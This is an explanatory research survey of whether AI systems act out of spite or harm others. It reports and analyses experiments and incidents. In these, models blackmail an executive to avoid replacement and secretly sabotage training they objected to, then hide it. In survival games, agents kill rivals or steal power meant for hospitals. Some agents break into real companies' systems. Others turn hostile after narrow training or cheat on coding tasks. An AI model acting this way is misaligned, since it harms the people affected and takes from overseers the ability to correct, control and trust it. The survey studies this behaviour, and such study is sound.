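Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that the relationship he proposed might break down at higher levels of intelligence, because an AI might examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent. He suggested watching for intelligence and coherence to start rising together, as a sign that the more dangerous kind of misalignment was becoming likely. This already seems to be happening in language models, at least in simple choices, where more capable models have fewer circular preferences. There is no such clear trend in how consistent their errors are on long, difficult tasks, which are closer to what a superintelligence would have to do to carry out a lasting plan.

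## Whether present AI systems retaliate or do harm at a cost to themselves

An AI with perfectly consistent preferences could still want revenge, so measures of consistency don't show how it would treat people. Researchers have also put AI systems in situations where they could hurt someone and counted how often they did. Many of the systems chose harm, sometimes at a stated disadvantage to themselves. It is harder to tell whether they did harm as a side effect, as a means to a goal, for its own sake or by mistake, because the act can look the same in each case.

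### Paying to punish

In one test of whether people will give something up to punish a wrongdoer, one player divides points with another, and a bystander can give up points to take points away from the divider. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran this game with 4,068 language-model agents and 1,017 people. The agents used GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1, all of which newer models have since replaced.

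The divider had 30 points to share. The bystander had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The players were anonymous and met only once, so punishment couldn't earn the bystander a reputation or change how the divider treated it later.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 44.9 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30% of the time, for example, o3-mini would punish 83% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 95%. People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10, and the price affected them less. GPT-3.5 even punished more often when it had to pay more.

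Taken at face value, this punishment is closest to vengefulness, since the bystander gave up points to hurt someone who had behaved badly. The bystander gained nothing, so the punishment was not a means to a later benefit. A wish for equality doesn't explain it either. If the divider keeps 16 points and gives away 14, taking away the 16 widens the gap between divider and recipient from 2 points to 14.

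But the points were worth nothing to a language model, so an agent that gave up nine of them may have lost nothing it wanted. The models may simply have produced the choice that a person angry about unfairness would make. Liu and colleagues found that both agents and people punished more when they first had to report their emotions as numbers, and that the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. Being asked about emotions could make a model more likely to respond as an angry person would. The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took more account than the others of how many points they would lose by punishing, so newer models might also punish more selectively.

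The bystander in this game is not a victim, so the results are weak evidence about retaliation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied a game in which players can retaliate. In each round, they decide how much to put into a shared pot, and can then pay to penalise one another. Some people penalise the most generous players, perhaps in revenge for earlier penalties. Some of the AI agents also penalised generous players, but the penalties an agent had received in one round hardly predicted those it imposed in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12, so past penalties accounted for less than 2% of the variation. The models that penalised generous players most were already doing so in the first round, before anyone had received a penalty.

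The agents therefore don't seem to have been retaliating. If they wanted points, penalising generous players was probably self-defeating, because they spent points to discourage contributions to the pot. They may also have misunderstood the game, or copied a human habit without having the grievance that usually explains it.

### Blackmail and sabotage

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which models worked as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known experiment, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and that he had a damaging secret. Many of the 16 models tested threatened to reveal the secret unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version.

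The model used blackmail to prevent the replacement, and nothing in the setup required it to dislike the executive. If something else had been certain to prevent the replacement, the model would have had no reason to threaten him, so by the test that Ward and colleagues propose, it intended the threat only as a means to that end.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use at the time.

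Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's explanation that models trained on the many science fiction stories in which AIs rebel when someone tries to switch them off may repeat the plot under pressure. The company changed its training data and added material explaining the principles behind good behaviour. An improvement after such training fits the idea that the models had been imitating fiction, but the training could also have changed their goals.

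*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested more directly whether a model weighs a goal against the harm needed to protect it. The study used only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is now old. It combined 14 goals with 18 harmful acts to make 252 conflicts. In each conflict, the model had to do the harm or lose the goal. The stakes ranged from short delays to 100 deaths.

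Jaipersaud and Creager first asked the model to compare the goals with one another, and then the harms, so that they could place each on a scale. They then predicted how strongly the model would favour the harmful option with a simple formula:

preference for harm = α + β × (importance of the goal) − γ × (severity of the harm)

Here α, β and γ are numbers fitted to the model's choices. The formula accounted for 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting. The model was more willing to do harm when the goal was more important and less willing when the harm was more severe.

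This is evidence against spite in this model. A spiteful model would have been more likely to choose the harmful option when the harm was worse. Instead, harm counted against the option, though a sufficiently important goal could outweigh it. But the researchers had assigned the goals, so the model may have pursued them only because it was instructed to.

The way in which the model met the conflict mattered too. For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager built longer fictional scenes.

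| What the model had to do | How often it chose harm |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Act by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Work in a mailbox, having been told that only the harmful act would save its goal | 45.3% |
| Work in the same mailbox, but infer which act would save its goal | 25.4% |
| Find the relevant messages first, then make the inference | 2.8% |

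The last figure, 2.8%, is a share of all runs, including the 84% in which the model neither did the harm nor refused. More than one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. A more capable model that found the messages every time might therefore do harm in far more than 2.8% of runs, even if it were no more willing to do it.

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues experimented with much newer models, which sometimes acted on objections that nobody had assigned to them as goals. In one scenario, researchers on a fictional project at an AI company were about to train a model in a way that might remove its ability to say it withdrew consent. The agent helping with the work had objected and lost the argument. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

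Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In the main example, the team would have believed the training had worked if the project leader had not asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 also interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, but each interfered openly in some runs, from 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

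Gemini used sabotage to stop an experiment it had judged to be wrong, and it hid the sabotage because it expected the team to restart the work if they noticed. An agent that wanted revenge for losing the argument might have damaged something else the project leader cared about, but Lynch and colleagues don't describe Gemini doing this.

The researchers were searching for failures and had refined the scenario partly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have raised Gemini's score. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test. By the statistical method Lynch and colleagues use, a model that never secretly sabotaged the work in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time.

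In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an assistant to help him mislead his investors. GPT-5.5 helped him in some runs. In another run, it helped at first, then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop. Helping him harmed the investors and warning them harmed him, but neither act required ill will towards the people it harmed.

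### Killing and stealing to survive

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where they had to collect energy to stay alive. The instructions did not tell them to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. Standing still used 1 unit a step and moving used 2. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had.

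Without further supplies, killing the other agent could extend an agent's life from about 20 steps to about 40 at most. Killing was still a reasonable way to survive, because the agents could see only a small area and didn't know there was nothing to find.

| Model | Attacks with the ordinary instructions | Attacks when told it was in a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
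| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |

The columns differ only in one sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The study's text and table show opposite effects for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so that result is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared energy in 83.3% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that they reflected a genuine survival instinct, which the model set aside when nothing real was at stake. But the ordinary instructions also described a world of grid squares and energy points, which no model had much reason to treat as real. The word "game" may have led GPT-4o to draw on stories and rules about fair play. The percentages also match six trials per condition, with attacks falling from five to one. If there were only six, chance alone would produce a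 difference this large about 8% of the time.

Agents sometimes gave their reasons before attacking and apologised to their victims. One wrote, "No hard feelings." An agent that killed for energy and wanted nothing else would have no reason to be cruel or to apologise, so the apologies seem more like something learned from people.

In a second test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north, but the path led through poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o went in only a third of the trials, although it always went when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went. They travelled 6.7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that they often died on the way. Going was self-defeating if they predicted that they would die before reaching the treasure. But they were told only that they would die "soon", so they may have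 predicted that they would get there first, or given more weight to the order than to the warning.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, also gave agents the option of surviving by harming people. They tested 11 models, all now old, in 570 runs. Four copies of the same model had to stay alive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power a turn. They could draw on a shared battery or take power from a grid. The instructions said the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and forbade taking its power because doing so harmed people. Each theft gave the agent 10 units.

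Scarcity led to substantially more theft in nearly half of the models. But some groups stole even when they had started with enough power to survive, up to 36 times in a single run. In that run, each agent stole an average of nine times and took 90 units of power, when 13 units were enough to stay alive. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never stole.

The harm to the hospitals was a side effect, since an agent that wanted power would still have taken it if the hospitals had already closed. Taking far more than it needed fits Bostrom's argument that resources are useful for almost any goal. But these agents' only goal was to survive for 13 turns, so most of the extra power was useless to them. They may have a habit of collecting whatever a game offers. The agents that left the grid alone survived only half the time, although all of them could have survived by cooperating.

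Mohammadi and Yavari then added simulated guilt. Each theft raised a guilt score, and once the score was high enough, the agent's next instructions described the guilt in words. This reduced thefts by up to 54%. If a few words about guilt can have that effect, the original behaviour probably didn't come from a strong, settled preference.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now outdated, but newer ones also escalate.

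In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they meant to do, and could lie. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

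The rules encouraged this, because the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Attacks weakened both sides' forces, but no rule required a model to take deaths into account. Nuclear weapons were therefore often a good way to win, and a model could use them without any wish to hurt anyone.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game in which each side feared that the other would strike first. The other two cases involved GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. A rule that simulated accidents turned both choices into all-out war. Payne describes these as choices of all-out war in some footnotes, but his main account makes clear that they were accidents.

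The rule gave each nuclear action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The final warning was one step below all-out war, so any accident at that level would have started the war. An agent that took ten nuclear actions would have a 40% to 80% chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 was in the position of Schelling's speeding driver, who can make a threat convincing only by risking a crash. It did not choose either war, but both resulted from its strategy.

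GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time in games without one, losing all four against other models, but used them every time in games with a deadline and won six of eight. Payne suggests that training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The AI in the earlier launch example similarly gambled because it expected people to switch it off within the hour.

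The other side backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear actions, which included threats and alerts. By the earlier formula, a threat with a 25% chance of success is worth making only if the gain from success is more than three times the loss from failure. A model whose main goal was to avoid war would have stopped making such threats, but one aiming to win whatever the consequences might have continued, because a failed threat often did little harm to its position under these rules.

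Gemini used the most extreme language. In one game it threatened the other side's cities and wrote, "we either win together or perish together", but it did not launch an all-out attack. It also wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Schelling described the same reasoning, and Gemini could have learned it from the many books and articles about him.

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when it was losing. Refusing to concede could be self-defeating if a small concession would have prevented a larger loss. But every game ended with a winner, so a model that cared only about winning had little reason to make concessions that would merely slow its defeat. The instructions also described one leader as wanting to challenge the established order and the other as worried about looking weak.

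Another experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), gave nine models the same crisis in different languages. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. The game framing made these models more willing to discuss a launch, but it made GPT-4o less willing to kill another agent for energy.

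In that experiment only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the opponent and ends the game. In Payne's games, both sides have them, but no model's power supply depends on the cities it attacks. So none of these simulations tests whether an AI would start a war that ruined its own future. They show that models will use nuclear weapons when this helps them win, and that a simulated accident can then escalate the conflict further than they chose.

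### Malice after narrow training

The clearest expressions of ill will came from models given narrow training that seemed unrelated to it. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. They then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

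In another version, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but the model trained on it did not become hostile. The first model seems to have become hostile because the assistant in its training examples was harming people who trusted it.

Later work supports the idea that the model had learned to play a bad character. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strong when it processed the words of morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this pattern, the model's answers became more hostile, and when they weakened it, the answers became less so. Training on a few hundred examples of good answers undid most of the damage.

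Anthropic found a related effect the same year in models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Some of them also became deceptive and tried to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in that setting, the models still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The difference probably came from what cheating implied about the kind of assistant that would do it.

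GPT-4o gave up nothing by saying that people should suffer, and it usually answered the same questions normally, so these answers are limited evidence that it wanted harm as an end in itself, even if they seem to express that. Researchers would have better evidence of spite if such a model gave up something it was otherwise working for in order to hurt someone. The results still show how an AI could become hostile even if its developers never rewarded hostility. They also fit Amodei's suggestion that training selects among characters that a model has already learned.

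### Incidents with real victims

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After one of the library's maintainers rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which would make it a means to an end.

It also looks like revenge, because the attack came after the rejection and criticised the maintainer who had rejected the code. We can't tell from one incident which it was. An agent that only wanted its code accepted would have had no reason to attack the maintainer once he clearly wouldn't change his mind, or once another maintainer had accepted the code, while an agent that wanted to punish him might have done so anyway. Angry posts about rejected work are also common online, so the agent may have followed a familiar pattern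 without either aim.

A larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On this account, the break-in was a means of doing well in the test, and the damage to the company was a side effect. The agents' numbers made them dangerous, but METR's finding gives no sign that they were hostile to Hugging Face.

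Anthropic has also reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which the models might have been able to reach the internet. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests ask a model to break into systems, so unauthorised access doesn't by itself show that a model wanted to hurt the organisations. The model could have been pursuing its task without regard for them, or have mistaken a real system for part of the test.

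### Imitation, goals or spite

Each of these results can be explained without spite. The models may have imitated what people do in similar situations, or harmed someone to achieve a goal.

Imitation best explains why small changes of wording matter so much. Telling an agent that it is in a game, asking about its emotions or describing its guilt changes how the scene resembles its training text, but doesn't change the payoffs. Imitation also explains why agents apologise before a killing, and why training on insecure code leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions. It is a weaker explanation of the sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took different forms in different runs but kept serving the same purpose.

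Pursuing a goal explains that sabotage, the break-in at Hugging Face and GPT-5.2's late escalation. It also explains why Qwen2.5 did more harm for more important goals. But an agent with a stable goal should usually respond to how much it loses by an act, and the agents in the punishment game often didn't. An agent also seems to have little reason to cut off a hospital for power it could never use.

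Spite could explain why models punished dividers and why models trained on insecure code were hostile. No experiment described here shows a model giving up something it demonstrably wanted, with nothing to gain, to make someone else worse off. That is weak evidence that present models lack spite, because few of the experiments gave them a chance to do this.

Behaviour a model learned by imitation can still be spiteful. A model would be vengeful if it had learned from vengeful people so thoroughly that it pursued revenge in unfamiliar situations and accepted real losses to get it.

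Economists use an experiment called the money-burning game to test whether people will pay to harm others. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), each participant received 40 tokens worth £0.40 and could spend them to reduce the earnings of others, some of whom had used a language model to do their work. No one gained from the reduction, and the researchers told the participants so.

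To test whether an AI would harm another agent at a loss to itself, researchers need a loss that matters to the AI, and losing promised points may not matter to it. They could give an agent a limited number of steps to finish a task, after checking that it tries to finish and succeeds less often with fewer steps. The agent could then give up some of its steps to take steps away from another agent. The two would never meet again, and the first agent would have good reason to believe that nobody would learn what it had done. In some runs, the other agent would already have spoiled the first agent's work.

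| Change to the experiment | If the agent imitates people | If it only wants to finish its task | If it has spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming the other agent no longer helps with the task | Depends on how the scene reads | It stops | It continues |
| The wording no longer resembles a story of revenge or rebellion | It does less harm | No change | No change |
| The same price buys a larger loss for the other agent | Depends on how the scene reads | No change | It does more harm |

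If harm continued only after the other agent had spoiled its work, the spite would be vengefulness rather than generalised spite.

The last row also allows researchers to measure the spite. In the earlier bargaining example, an agent with spite a counted each unit another agent lost as a gain of a units. It should therefore spend c steps to take away h when

a × h > c

Suppose an agent will use 1 step to take away 20 but not to take away 5. Its value of a is then between 0.05 and 0.2. The researchers could repeat the measurement with the same trade-offs in very different settings, such as a shared computer and a shared kitchen. If a stayed in that range, the agent would probably have a stable preference for harm. If a changed with the description, imitation would be the better explanation.

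The hardest part would be keeping the agent from recognising the experiment. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people far less often when it wrote that it was being tested, so an agent that used no steps to do harm might have held back only because it recognised the test.
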